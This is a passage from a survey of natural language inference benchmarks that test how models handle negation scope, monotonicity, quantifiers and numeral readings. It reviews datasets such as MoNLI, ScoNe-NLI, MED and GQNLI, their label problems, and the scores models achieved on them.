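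In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), de Paiva, Gao and colleagues used models to find doubtful labels in 279 pairs based on mathematical abstracts. If at least four of five models disagreed with the human label, the researchers discussed the pair again and discarded it if they considered it controversial. All five models agreed with one another on 163 pairs, and they matched the human label on 155 of those. In one disputed pair, the premise is "We worked through numerous examples" and the hypothesis is "We worked through two examples". The mathematicians called this an entailment and the models did not. It is an entailment if "two" means at least two, but not if it means exactly two.

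### Logical facts or human judgements

Researchers have argued since 2005 about what a label should record. According to *Curing the SICK*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch wanted dataset makers to specify which kinds of inference and world knowledge were allowed. Manning replied in 2006 that untrained people should label pairs as they would in real life, without definitions or guidelines. The large datasets mostly followed Manning. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski go further and want models to predict the full distribution of human judgements, because a single label hides disagreements that are real and repeatable.

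A distribution is the better target for a model that has to predict how people will understand a sentence, but it is less suited to a test of composition. A compositional account predicts whether one sentence follows from another once the words, the structure and the referents are fixed. In the campaign example it predicts no entailment, because a third campaign might have been better still. The 66 votes for entailment don't refute that prediction, since the voters may have assumed that there were only two campaigns. A model could match their votes by treating the two campaigns as the only ones, without representing what "better" and "best" contribute to the meaning.

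A split vote doesn't prove that several labels are correct. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect labels for sentences like "She began the book", where the reader has to supply an activity such as reading. Only one label was typically correct, but annotators disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario. People may also repair an odd sentence instead of taking it literally. This may be why JSICK's annotators kept many of their labels after researchers swapped the particles that mark subject and object.

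Tests of composition should therefore use labels that experts derive from a stated reading, including whether "a man" refers to the same man in both sentences and whether "two" means at least two. Experts may end up testing agreement with their own theory instead of knowledge of the language, so human judgements are a useful check. If nearly everyone who receives the same instructions chooses the expert's label, a model's error on that pair is hard to blame on the label. If people disagree, the experts can look for a second reading. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) propose rewriting an ambiguous sentence as several unambiguous ones before classifying it. For the woman with the black bag, this would mean one pair about the same woman, labelled contradiction, and another about two different women, labelled neutral.

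## Controlled tests of negation and its scope

Flowers are plants, so "The three children are holding flowers" entails "The three children are holding plants". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the entailment. If the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, but children who are not holding flowers may still be holding ferns.

| Change from premise to hypothesis | Label without "not" | Label with "not" |
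|---|---|---|
| "flowers" becomes "plants" | Entailment | Neutral |
| "plants" becomes "flowers" | Neutral | Entailment |

Treating negation words as a clue to contradiction doesn't help here, because none of these pairs is a contradiction.

### MoNLI: changing one noun under "not"

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built a dataset of such pairs called MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI). They took a random sentence from SNLI, chose a noun, and looked it up in WordNet, a database that links words to more general and more specific ones. They swapped the noun for one of these words if the new word occurred in SNLI's training data and the resulting sentence was natural. Each swap produced two pairs, one in each direction. One is an entailment and the other is neutral, so a model that always gives the same label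 scores 50%.

The noun is in the scope of "not" in 1,202 of the 2,678 pairs, and nothing reverses the inference in the other 1,476. After training on SNLI, BERT scored 94.4% on the pairs without a reversal and 2.2% on the negated ones. Guessing on the negated pairs would have scored closer to 50%, so BERT must have used the relation between the nouns, such as flowers being plants, and nearly always given the label that would have been right without "not".

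SNLI has only 38 pairs with a negation in both sentences, but the results were almost the same when Geiger and colleagues added MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs. The MultiNLI pairs may seldom require a model to reverse an inference.

### ScoNe-NLI: six arrangements of negation

A model could solve MoNLI by reversing the inference whenever it finds a "not", without working out what the "not" applies to. To detect this, *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) turns each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated pairs into a set of six. In the slightly shortened examples below, the hypothesis is the premise with "horse" replaced by "racehorse". The last two columns show whether two faulty strategies give the right label. One ignores negation, and the other reverses the inference if there is exactly one negation.

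| Condition | Premise | Gold label | Ignoring negation | Counting negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | The cowboy fell off a horse | Neutral | Right | Right |
| One, not affecting the noun | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | Neutral | Right | Wrong |
| Two, neither affecting the noun | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | Neutral | Right | Right |
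| Two, one cancelling the other | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | Neutral | Right | Right |
| One, affecting the noun | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | Entailment | Wrong | Right |
| Two, one affecting the noun | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | Entailment | Wrong | Wrong |

Each strategy gets four of the six conditions right and scores 66.7% overall. A researcher therefore needs the scores for the separate conditions to tell whether a model with an average near 67% ignored negation or miscounted its effects.

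The example with "not proud" tests scope and also whether a model knows that "proud that" implies the truth of what follows, even when negated. Grammatically, "not" applies to the whole of "proud that he fell off a horse", but readers still conclude that the cowboy fell. A model without that knowledge could identify the scope correctly and still get this pair wrong.

She and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on several combinations of datasets. One combination included pairs that Hossain and colleagues had made by adding "not" to existing NLI sentences.

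| Condition | Standard NLI data | Plus Hossain's negated pairs | Plus MoNLI | Plus MoNLI and ScoNe-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | 96.5% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 100% |
| One, not affecting the noun | 97.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Two, neither affecting the noun | 97.0% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two, one cancelling the other | 96.5% | 73.2% | 4.5% | 100% |
| One, affecting the noun | 3.0% | 20.5% | 100% | 100% |
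| Two, one affecting the noun | 5.0% | 17.5% | 100% | 100% |

When trained on standard data, RoBERTa scores almost exactly the same as a program that ignores negation. Training on Hossain's pairs helped only a little, perhaps because most of them don't involve general and specific words.

In the MoNLI column, RoBERTa was right on every pair with a single negation that doesn't affect the noun, so it had apparently learned to do more than count negations. It also did well when a sentence had two negations and only one affected the noun, but it failed when one negation cancelled another. These scores fit a model that reverses the inference if any negation applies to the noun and never reverses it back. DeBERTa, a later encoder, showed a similar pattern, scoring 8.9% on the cancelling pairs and at least 87.5% on the rest.

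### NaN-NLI: negation inside a phrase

In the MoNLI examples, "not" negates a whole clause, but it can also negate only part of one. "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" entails that she felt betrayed, because "not" applies only to "for the first time". For *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) collected premises of this kind from a reference grammar of English and wrote roughly five hypotheses for each. Their test suite, NaN-NLI, has 258 pairs, of which 45% are contradictions, 38% entailments and 17% neutral.

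They added three kinds of tag:

- **Type of negation:** for example, whether the negation attaches to the verb, and whether it applies to the whole clause.
- **Construction:** for example, "not" with a quantifier or "not" with "only".
- **Edit:** how the hypothesis differs from the premise, such as moving "not" or changing a number.

The edit tags make NaN-NLI more informative than a dataset that only marks whether negation is present. Moving one word turns "He was here not ten minutes ago" into "He was not here ten minutes ago", so the pair tests whether a model accounts for the position of "not". But more than half the hypotheses involve at least two edits, so it isn't always clear which edit caused an error.

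RoBERTa scored an F1 of 0.58 on NaN-NLI after training on MultiNLI, compared with 0.86 on MultiNLI's own pairs with negation. Further training on Hossain's pairs raised its score to 0.63. That model's error rates varied widely by construction:

| Construction | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a quantifier | not many | 55.9% |
| "Not" with a negative prefix | not unattractive | 42.3% |
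| Other negative words | in no time; rarely | 33.3% |
| "Not" with an expression of degree | not very confident | 30.0% |
| "Not" with "even" or "only" | not only Ed | 26.1% |
| "Not" in a clause without a verb | someone not afraid of risks | 7.7% |
| "Not" with a prepositional phrase | not for the first time | 6.7% |
| "Not" in coordination | not on Friday but on Saturday | 0% |
| "Not that" | not that you'll need them | 0% |

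The groups average fewer than 30 pairs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between quantifiers and coordination is too large to be due to chance.

Some of the apparent quantifier errors may be mistakes in the labels. In one pair, the premise is that a company was ranked in the top ten "not two years ago", and the hypothesis is that it was ranked there one year ago. Truong and colleagues label this a contradiction, and RoBERTa predicted "neutral". "Not two years ago" normally means less than two years ago, which leaves open whether the company was in the top ten one year ago, so "neutral" seems the better label. In another pair, the premise is that three of them made a mistake, and the hypothesis is that one of them didn't. This is also labelled a contradiction, although the group might include a fourth person who made no mistake.

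Truong and colleagues also counted how often a model labelled every hypothesis for a premise correctly. The best model did so for 14 of the 48 premises. An independent 63% chance of getting each pair right would give only about four, so its errors cluster by premise. RoBERTa seems to have handled some of these phrases reliably and misread others, as it would if it had learned particular phrases rather than a general way of finding what "not" applies to.

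### Early prompted models

In January 2023, She and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, on ScoNe-NLI. They tried six wordings of the question, each with and without worked examples. The best combination asked the model to reason step by step and gave it examples. It scored 82% overall, but the conditions differed greatly:

- It scored 97% to 99% on the three conditions where no negation affects the noun.
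- It scored 89% when one negation cancelled another.
- It scored 69% when a single negation affected the noun.
- It scored 43% when there were two negations and only one affected the noun.

RoBERTa did a more extreme version of this after standard training. The 89% is poor evidence that InstructGPT could work out that two negations cancel out, since ignoring both negations gives the same label.

Worked examples sometimes lowered scores. For one wording, all four examples had two negations with only one affecting the noun. Adding them lowered InstructGPT's score on sentences of that same kind from 44% to 34%, while its score on sentences without negation rose from 79% to 92%. The examples seem to have helped the model compare "horse" with "racehorse" without helping it use the negation.

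One wording scored exactly 50% in all six conditions, probably because she and her colleagues counted any response without the word "yes" as "neutral". This wording asked for a label, and its worked examples used "entailment" and "neutral", so a correct answer of "entailment" would have counted as "neutral".

She et al. also asked InstructGPT to complete short stories. In one, Glen either is or is not a fan of learning maths, and then finds out that his new school requires calculus. The completions made sense in 92% of cases without examples and 95% with them. They conclude that the model could reason about negation but struggled to do so in the NLI format. That's possible, but the stories are an easier test. A writer can continue Glen's story sensibly by noticing whether he likes maths, without working out which way an entailment runs.

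*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested InstructGPT and two older model families on six negation benchmarks. Larger models were often no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less sensitive, although training to follow instructions reduced this problem.

### Small open models in 2026

Researchers in 2026 were still testing small models, which take little compute to run and modify. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) asked two of them to mark the scope of a negation directly. For example, the scope in "I do not call customer service often" is "call customer service often". The prompts included ten solved examples but no instructions.

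Qwen3-4B, the newer of the two, was correct on 76.0% of sentences when it had to copy out the scope and 69.8% when it had to bracket it. When it had to give only the last word of the scope, it scored 32.6%, below the 56.9% of a simple heuristic. Copying out the scope includes producing its last word, so this inconsistency suggests that the model doesn't identify scope reliably. But Qwen had to infer the task from the examples, and "give the last word of the part that 'not' applies to" is not an easy rule to infer.

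Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, tried to improve models' handling of negation with extra training. They trained models to predict from a Wikipedia sentence whether the next sentence contained a negation. Different versions of the training data used single words such as "not", phrases such as "no longer", and affixal negation (a negative prefix or suffix, as in "unable" or "careless").

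They then fine-tuned the encoders on SNLI and prompted the generative models without examples. The table gives each model's score without the extra training and its best score with it:

| Model | Negated MoNLI, before | Negated MoNLI, after | ScoNe-NLI, before | ScoNe-NLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 6.0% | 19.5% | 62.8% | 64.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6.0% | 21.5% | 64.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 43.5% | 51.0% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
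| Llama3.2-3B | 48.5% | 50.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 49.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Tan and Blanco present these as gains in understanding negation. The encoders did improve on negated MoNLI, but they stayed far below the 50% that a model would get by always giving the same label. On ScoNe-NLI, none of the models reached the 66.7% that a model can score by ignoring negation. The largest gain, Llama3.2-3B's 11 points, could have come from getting better at comparing nouns while still ignoring "not". Scores for each of the six conditions would show whether it did, but they report only the average for these models.

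Qwen2-0.5B's scores of about 50% are even less informative. A model that always answered "no" would score the same, so Qwen2-0.5B may not have been doing the task at all.

The study's title says that affixal negations "yield better negation understanding", and training on them gave most models their largest gains on a reading-comprehension test. The inference tests support this less well. RoBERTa's score on ScoNe-NLI fell to 61.7% after the affixal training, and its best score on negated MoNLI came from training on phrases. After extra training on all three types, RoBERTa got every hypothesis right for 13 premises in NaN-NLI, up from 12.

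### Negated questions about probability

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 prompted models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on words such as "probably", "might" and "must". They put the negation in the question. For example, a model might read that Savir must be at the party, then answer whether it is true that he will probably be there (correct answer "yes") or whether it is false that he will probably be there (correct answer "no").

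Averaged over all the models, accuracy was lower on every type of negated question:

| Question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0% | Is it false that…? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that…? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8% |
| Is it probable that…? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5% |
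| Does it follow that…? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2% |

They also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy averaged 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Two of the strongest models had much larger gaps. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

These results don't show that the models can't understand "not". In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" asks for agreement, and someone who thinks he will be there says "yes". Hasan and colleagues count that answer as wrong. They acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest that it confuses the models, but a model that consistently chose the everyday reading would score very low without being confused. Negated questions are generally difficult to check. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a study of whether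 models repeat their answer when a question is negated, reports that a model and a human majority agreed on 96.7% of judgements about grammar but only 84.6% of those about scope.

Some of the answers to "Is it false that…?" are also doubtful. The premise that Savir might be at the party doesn't imply that he will probably be there, so Hasan and colleagues count "no" as the right answer when they ask whether the second claim is true, and "yes" when they ask whether it is false. But the premise doesn't make the claim false either, so the "yes" answer treats a neutral pair as a contradiction. Opus 4.7 got only 24.8% of the negated questions about invalid inferences right, against 76.2% of those about valid ones, and the labels may account for part of that difference.

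Many models tended to answer "yes", or tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose answer is "yes" and one on questions whose answer is "no". Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, the level expected from random answers. The number was ten when they left out the negated questions, which suggests that this weakness has little to do with negation. They switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores probably underestimate what the reasoning models can do.

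Scores for the leading models of late 2026 on MoNLI, ScoNe-NLI or NaN-NLI are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns logic programs, sets of formal rules in which "not" can have several exact definitions. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% at applying whichever of four definitions they were given, so they have some command of negation as an operation. English is a different test because the model must work out which words a "not" applies to.

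### What high scores after training mean

Encoders do almost perfectly after training on ScoNe-NLI itself. RoBERTa got every test pair right in She et al.'s experiments. Tan and Blanco's RoBERTa-large scored between 97.5% and 100% on the six conditions, and 100% on all six if it had the extra training on negation first. BERT-large scored at least 93.5% on each. These results show that encoders can learn how "not" affects an inference.

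They also can't come from memorising pairs, because the nouns that change in the test pairs differ from those in the training pairs. But this check is narrow, because the 200 pairs in MoNLI's test set change only six nouns, and two of them, "dog" and "building", account for 152 pairs. ScoNe-NLI uses the same split.

A model can also succeed on MoNLI's negated pairs by reversing every inference, because "not" always applies to the noun that changes, in both the training and the test pairs. After training on the negated pairs, BERT scored 90.0% on the negated test pairs, but a simple model that ignores word order scored 95.5%. Some models may have learned to reverse all inferences, including those without negation. One scored 96.2% on the test pairs, but its SNLI score fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. BERT stayed at about 90% on SNLI, which suggests that it had learned to treat negated sentences differently.

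ScoNe-NLI prevents that shortcut, but its training set contains about 1,000 examples of each of the six conditions, so a model trained on it never has to work out an unfamiliar arrangement of negations. The RoBERTa model trained on MoNLI but not ScoNe-NLI had to do this, and its score of 4.5% on cancelling negations is the best evidence here about systematicity. It had learned that a negation reverses an inference, but it didn't apply the reversal twice.

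A model can get a perfect score on ScoNe-NLI without learning the general rule that each additional negation reverses the inference again. She et al. describe two programs that solve all six conditions without this rule. One checks whether each of the two negations applies to the noun and reverses the inference if exactly one does. The other counts the negations that apply and reverses the inference if there is one. "It is not true that there is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" has three negations that apply to the noun, so it entails the same sentence about a racehorse. A model that reverses the inference only when the count is one would answer "neutral". ScoNe-NLI has no sentences like this, though people might find them difficult too.

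## Controlled tests of quantifiers and numerals

"Not" reverses the direction of entailment for everything in its scope, but a quantifier can affect its noun and verb phrase differently. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". The hypothesis replaces "tall man" with the more general "man", "not" reverses the direction of entailment, and the noun position of "every" reverses it back. If "some" replaced "every", only "not" would reverse the direction, and the entailment would fail because the cook who ran might be a short man.

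### MED: upward and downward pairs

In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) took that pair from the linguistics literature for their Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). Most of MED's 5,382 pairs come from crowd workers, who didn't need to know anything about monotonicity. A program parsed ordinary sentences and worked out whether each phrase was in an upward or a downward position. Workers then replaced one underlined phrase in a sentence with something more specific, changing "Tom hardly ever listens to music" to "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll", for example. The phrase's position determined the label, which was entailment for a downward position and non-entailment for an upward one.

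The workers wrote 15,339 hypotheses, and three workers judged each pair. Yanaka and colleagues kept only the 22% of pairs for which all three agreed with the computed label. This filter reduces label errors, but it limits this part of MED to inferences that people find easy. Yanaka and colleagues also swapped the premise and hypothesis in some pairs to get hypotheses that were more general than their premises.

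The other 1,314 pairs come from eleven linguistics publications, FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostic set. In total, MED has 1,820 upward pairs, 3,270 downward pairs and 292 non-monotone pairs, such as "Exactly one man ran quickly" and "Exactly one man ran". The table shows the accuracy of three models. BiMPM and KIM are older than BERT, and KIM uses a database of word relations.

| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward | Non-monotone |
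|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5% | 57.6% | 27.4% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% | 53.1% |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% | 7.5% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% |
| BERT | MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% | 59.9% |
| Always the group's most common label | None | 65.5% | 63.4% | 94.9% |

After training on MultiNLI, BERT was right on 82.7% of the upward pairs but only 22.8% of the downward ones. Random guessing would score about 50%, so BERT must have followed some rule that gives the wrong answer in downward positions. KIM's scores show a similar gap, which suggests that giving a model more information about words doesn't solve the problem. Yanaka and colleagues write that all the models did better on upward pairs, but BiMPM's score was slightly lower on those pairs.

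BERT may have treated every position as upward. Or it may have used a cruder rule and predicted entailment whenever the hypothesis was shorter than the premise. These two rules usually give the same answer, because dropping words usually makes a phrase more general. They differ for "or", since "sang or danced" is both longer and more general than "sang". MED's tags for "and" and "or" therefore help to tell them apart:

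| Kind of pair | Example | Gold label | Treating every position as upward | Preferring shorter hypotheses | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, "and" | Every man sang and danced → Every man sang | Entailment | Right | Right | 94.3% |
| Downward, "and" | No man sang and danced → No man sang | Non-entailment | Wrong | Wrong | 24.5% |
| Upward, "or" | Every man sang → Every man sang or danced | Entailment | Right | Wrong | 4.2% |
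| Downward, "or" | No man sang or danced → No man sang | Entailment | Wrong | Right | 80.4% |

BERT's scores are consistent with the preference for shorter hypotheses, so much of its success on upward pairs may have nothing to do with monotonicity. Length can't explain all of that success, though, because BERT also correctly labeled 81.0% of the upward pairs that depend on word knowledge, such as the change from "reading a magazine" to "reading a book".

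### What extra training changed

Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MultiNLI's training set, which gave BERT few examples to learn from. To test whether more examples would help, they added HELP to the training data, a set of about 36,000 automatically generated pairs with nearly three times as many downward inferences as upward ones. BERT's accuracy on downward pairs rose from 22.8% to 70.3%, but its accuracy on upward pairs fell by about seven points.

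The gain doesn't show that BERT had learned to work out the direction. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7% on the 240 MED pairs in which two reversals cancel out, like the one about the cook. Before the extra training, BERT could get these pairs right by ignoring both reversals. Afterwards, it seems to have reversed the inference only once, much as RoBERTa did with cancelling negations after training on MoNLI.

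Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on sets of 5,000 HELP pairs with different proportions of upward and downward inferences. BERT did better on upward pairs until downward pairs made up more than half of the training set, and then it did better on downward pairs. This suggests that it learned which direction was more common in training.

The models did particularly badly on "few". Of the 394 MED pairs that every model got wrong, 148 were downward inferences with "few". Yanaka and colleagues changed "few" to "a few", which is upward, and then deleted it. BERT gave the same answers each time, so its answers apparently did not depend on the word that determined the label.

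A program with explicit rules can work out the direction without much difficulty. Choi wrote one that agreed with MED on the direction of the edited position in 88.3% of pairs, although he revised the rules twice after checking them against MED. *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning* (2021) reports good performance in both directions from a tree-structured neural network.

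Neural networks can also learn what downward quantifiers mean. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes experiments in which networks learned to judge whether a made-up word applied to a represented situation. The networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2", but they eventually learned all three. This makes it less likely that BERT's trouble with downward pairs comes from a general inability of networks to represent such meanings. It doesn't show that the same networks would do well on MED, because judging a situation is a different task from comparing two sentences.

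### SICCK: inserting quantifiers into SICK sentences

*Synthetic Dataset for Evaluating Complex Compositional Knowledge for Natural Language Inference* (Akoju, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SICCK, a dataset of 1,304 pairs built from 15 pairs in SICK. The researchers inserted words such as "every", "exactly one", "not" and "happy" to modify the subject, verb or object in the premise, the hypothesis or both. The labels include "reverse entailment", which means that the hypothesis entails the premise but not the other way round.

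One original pair goes from "An old man is sitting in a field" to "A man is sitting in a field", an entailment. Adding the same word in different places changes the label:

- "Every old man is sitting in a field" still entails the original hypothesis.
- If the hypothesis becomes "Every man is sitting in a field", the label is reverse entailment.
- If the hypothesis becomes "A man is sitting in every field", the label is neutral.

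A model can't get all three right by associating "every" with one label. Akoju and colleagues tested DeBERTa and RoBERTa after training on other inference datasets:

| Inserted words | Pairs | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives and adverbs | 602 | 77.4% | 71.3% |
| Universal quantifiers ("every", "never") | 217 | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Existential quantifiers ("some", "exactly one") | 303 | 61.1% | 59.4% |
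| Negation ("no", "not every") | 167 | 30.5% | 35.3% |

The scores for negation look very poor, especially since 122 of the 167 pairs are neutral and always answering "neutral" would score 73%. But some of the labels are doubtful. Under the guidelines, "not every man" can include every man, so "Not every man is sitting" would be compatible with "Every man is sitting", although in English the two sentences contradict each other.

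"Every turtle is following the fish" and "Every fish is following the turtle" can both be true, but the guidelines also treat them as contradictory because the turtles and the fish form separate sets. By the same reasoning, "Every cat slept" would contradict "Every dog slept", though these can both be true too.

Fine-tuning on SICCK didn't help much. DeBERTa's best F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.59, but its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 60.5%. Akoju and colleagues conclude that composition is harder to learn than they expected. Inconsistent labels may also explain the result, because a model can't learn a consistent rule from them. Encoders learned ScoNe-NLI, whose labels follow a clear rule, almost perfectly.

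### GQNLI: a wider range of quantifiers

Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, studied 11 kinds of quantifier, including "most", "less than five" and "two thirds". They defined each as a relation between two sets. If $A$ is the set of dogs and $B$ is the set of things that barked, then

$$\text{most } A\ B:\ |A\cap B|>|A\setminus B|,\qquad \text{few } A\ B:\ |A\cap B|<|A\setminus B|.$$

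So "most dogs barked" means that more dogs barked than didn't, and "few dogs barked" means the opposite.

These definitions don't always match MED's. In MED, the noun position of "few" is downward, so "Few dogs barked" should entail "Few poodles barked", but it doesn't under the definition above. If three out of ten dogs barked, and those three were the only poodles, then few dogs barked but all the poodles did. English speakers use "few" to mean either a small number, which fits MED's classification, or a small proportion, which fits the definition above.

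Quantifiers appeared in about 10% of the hypotheses in the English datasets that Cui and colleagues examined, but "some", "all" and plain numerals made up more than 90% of these quantifiers. "Less than" with a number appeared only 24 times across six test sets. RoBERTa scored 85.5% on hypotheses with quantifiers, close to its overall score of 87.3%, but this average is a poor measure of how well it handles the rarer kinds.

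Their own test, GQNLI, has 300 pairs. They wrote 100 pairs by hand, choosing hypotheses that RoBERTa got wrong or was unsure about, then made variants by replacing words such as "dogs" with "cats". Two of them labelled the pairs and agreed closely (kappa 0.895). The three labels are equally common, so guessing would score about 33%.

The best model tested, a version of DeBERTa, scored 48.0%. The table shows its accuracy on pairs that contain each quantifier. Each sentence in a pair can contain up to three quantifiers.

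| Quantifier | Occurrences | DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| some | 27 | 81.5% |
| most | 18 | 66.7% |
| few | 9 | 55.6% |
| all | 51 | 54.9% |
| a fraction, such as "two thirds" | 24 | 50.0% |
| more than a number | 51 | 49.0% |
| a percentage | 45 | 48.9% |
| a plain numeral | 170 | 44.7% |
| each other | 36 | 44.4% |
| less than a number | 33 | 33.3% |
| between two numbers | 21 | 28.6% |

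DeBERTa's scores don't support Cui and colleagues' claim that quantifiers about counts are generally easier than those about proportions. Weighted by occurrence, its accuracy was about 48% for the counting quantifiers, from "some" to "between", and 53% for "most", "few", fractions and percentages. The gap between "more than" and "less than" is consistent with downward quantifiers being harder, but with so few occurrences it could be due to chance.

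The word substitutions are more revealing. In one premise, two thirds of six children wear red tops and one third wear green. The hypothesis is that between 80% and 90% of the children do not wear red. A version of DeBERTa correctly labelled this a contradiction, but changed its answer when the colours became beige and cyan. The colours don't affect the calculation, so a model that had worked out and compared the proportions should have given the same answer both times. This is a small but clear failure of systematicity.

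### Two readings of "two"

Cui and colleagues define a plain numeral as exact, so "two dogs ran" is true only if exactly two did. The other common reading is "at least two". If $n$ is the number of dogs that ran, the readings are

$$\text{exactly two: } n=2,\qquad \text{at least two: } n\ge 2.$$

Suppose the premise is "Three dogs ran" and the hypothesis is "Two dogs ran", and both describe the same dogs on the same occasion. The label is entailment if "two" means at least two, and contradiction if it means exactly two. A model can therefore get this pair wrong even if it combines the words correctly.

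People don't use the same reading everywhere. For TABVER, a system that checks claims against tables, Aly and Vlachos (2024) needed rules for interpreting numerals. Drawing on earlier work in linguistics, they say that numerals are typically exact in upward positions and mean "at least" in downward ones. "Not" and the noun position of "every" are both downward, so each changes the preferred reading:

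| Premise and hypothesis | "At least" | "Exactly" | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dogs ran → Two dogs ran | Entailment | Contradiction | Exactly |
| Two dogs ran → Three dogs ran | Neutral | Contradiction | Exactly |
| Mara did not eat two pears → Mara did not eat three pears | Entailment | Neutral | At least |
| Everyone who ate two pears felt ill → Everyone who ate three pears felt ill | Entailment | Neutral | At least |

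In the last pair, the numeral is part of the phrase that limits which people "everyone" covers. In "Every child ate two pears", the numeral is in the verb phrase, which is an upward position for "every", so the usual reading is still exact. A model has to work out the structure of the sentence to know which reading a person would prefer.

Aly and Vlachos point out that people often accept round numbers as approximations. For example, a fan might accept the claim that a footballer scored 100 goals if he scored 101, but would be less likely to accept a claim of 101 if he scored 100.

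"More than two" and "at most two" avoid the ambiguity, and fit into the same scheme as "every" and "some":

| Quantifier | Noun position | Verb-phrase position | Changing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than two | Upward: "More than two poodles barked" entails "More than two dogs barked" | Upward: "More than two dogs barked loudly" entails "More than two dogs barked" | "More than three" entails "more than two" |
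| at most two | Downward: "At most two dogs barked" entails "At most two poodles barked" | Downward: "At most two dogs barked" entails "At most two dogs barked loudly" | "At most two" entails "at most three" |

The ambiguity returns when the other sentence contains a plain numeral. In a Spanish pair that Cui and colleagues reproduce, the premise is that more than three people were injured in a crash, and the hypothesis is that four people were involved. The gold label is neutral, and a multilingual model was marked wrong for answering "entailment". But more than three people means at least four, so "entailment" is correct if "four" means at least four. Cui and colleagues present the pair as an error with quantifiers, but the label and the model's answer may differ only because "four" can mean either exactly four or at least four.

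### The numerical stress test

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, made a test that requires a model to compare numbers but not to calculate with them. They took sentences from algebra problems, such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement", and used rules to write hypotheses:

- **Entailment:** Change the number and add "more than" or "less than" so that the hypothesis is true, as in "less than 750 pounds".
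- **Contradiction:** Either change the number, or keep it and add "more than" or "less than".
- **Neutral:** Swap the premise and hypothesis of an entailment, so that "less than 750 pounds" comes first and "350 pounds" second.

The rules produced 7,596 pairs. Three people checked 100 of them, and at least two agreed with the label on 91. The six models tested, which were recurrent networks and simpler systems that predate BERT, all scored between 21.2% and 31.3%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

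Naik and colleagues compared the errors of the best and worst models. In 78% of the errors the two shared, the models wrongly predicted entailment, which the researchers attribute to the large word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In most of the other shared errors, the models labelled entailments containing "more than" or "less than" as contradictions. Crowd workers often used these phrases to write contradictions for MultiNLI, so the models may have learned to associate them with that label.

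Missing information about the size of numbers is a less likely explanation. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that standard word vectors accurately encode the size of numbers up to 1,000. A model that started with these vectors had the information to tell that 350 is less than 750, even if it didn't use it.

The labels assume that numerals are exact. If "350 pounds" meant "at least 350 pounds", several of them would change:

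| Hypothesis, given that Tim has 350 pounds | Label in the test | Label if "350" means at least 350 |
|---|---|---|
| more than 200 pounds | Entailment | Entailment |
| less than 750 pounds | Entailment | Neutral |
| 200 pounds | Contradiction | Entailment |
| 500 pounds | Contradiction | Neutral |
| less than 350 pounds | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| more than 350 pounds | Contradiction | Neutral |

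If "more than" and "less than" are equally common, a model that always used the "at least" reading would score about 58%. The labels are reasonable because the exact reading is the natural one for a weight of cement, but a model that scores near 58% may still be able to compare numbers.

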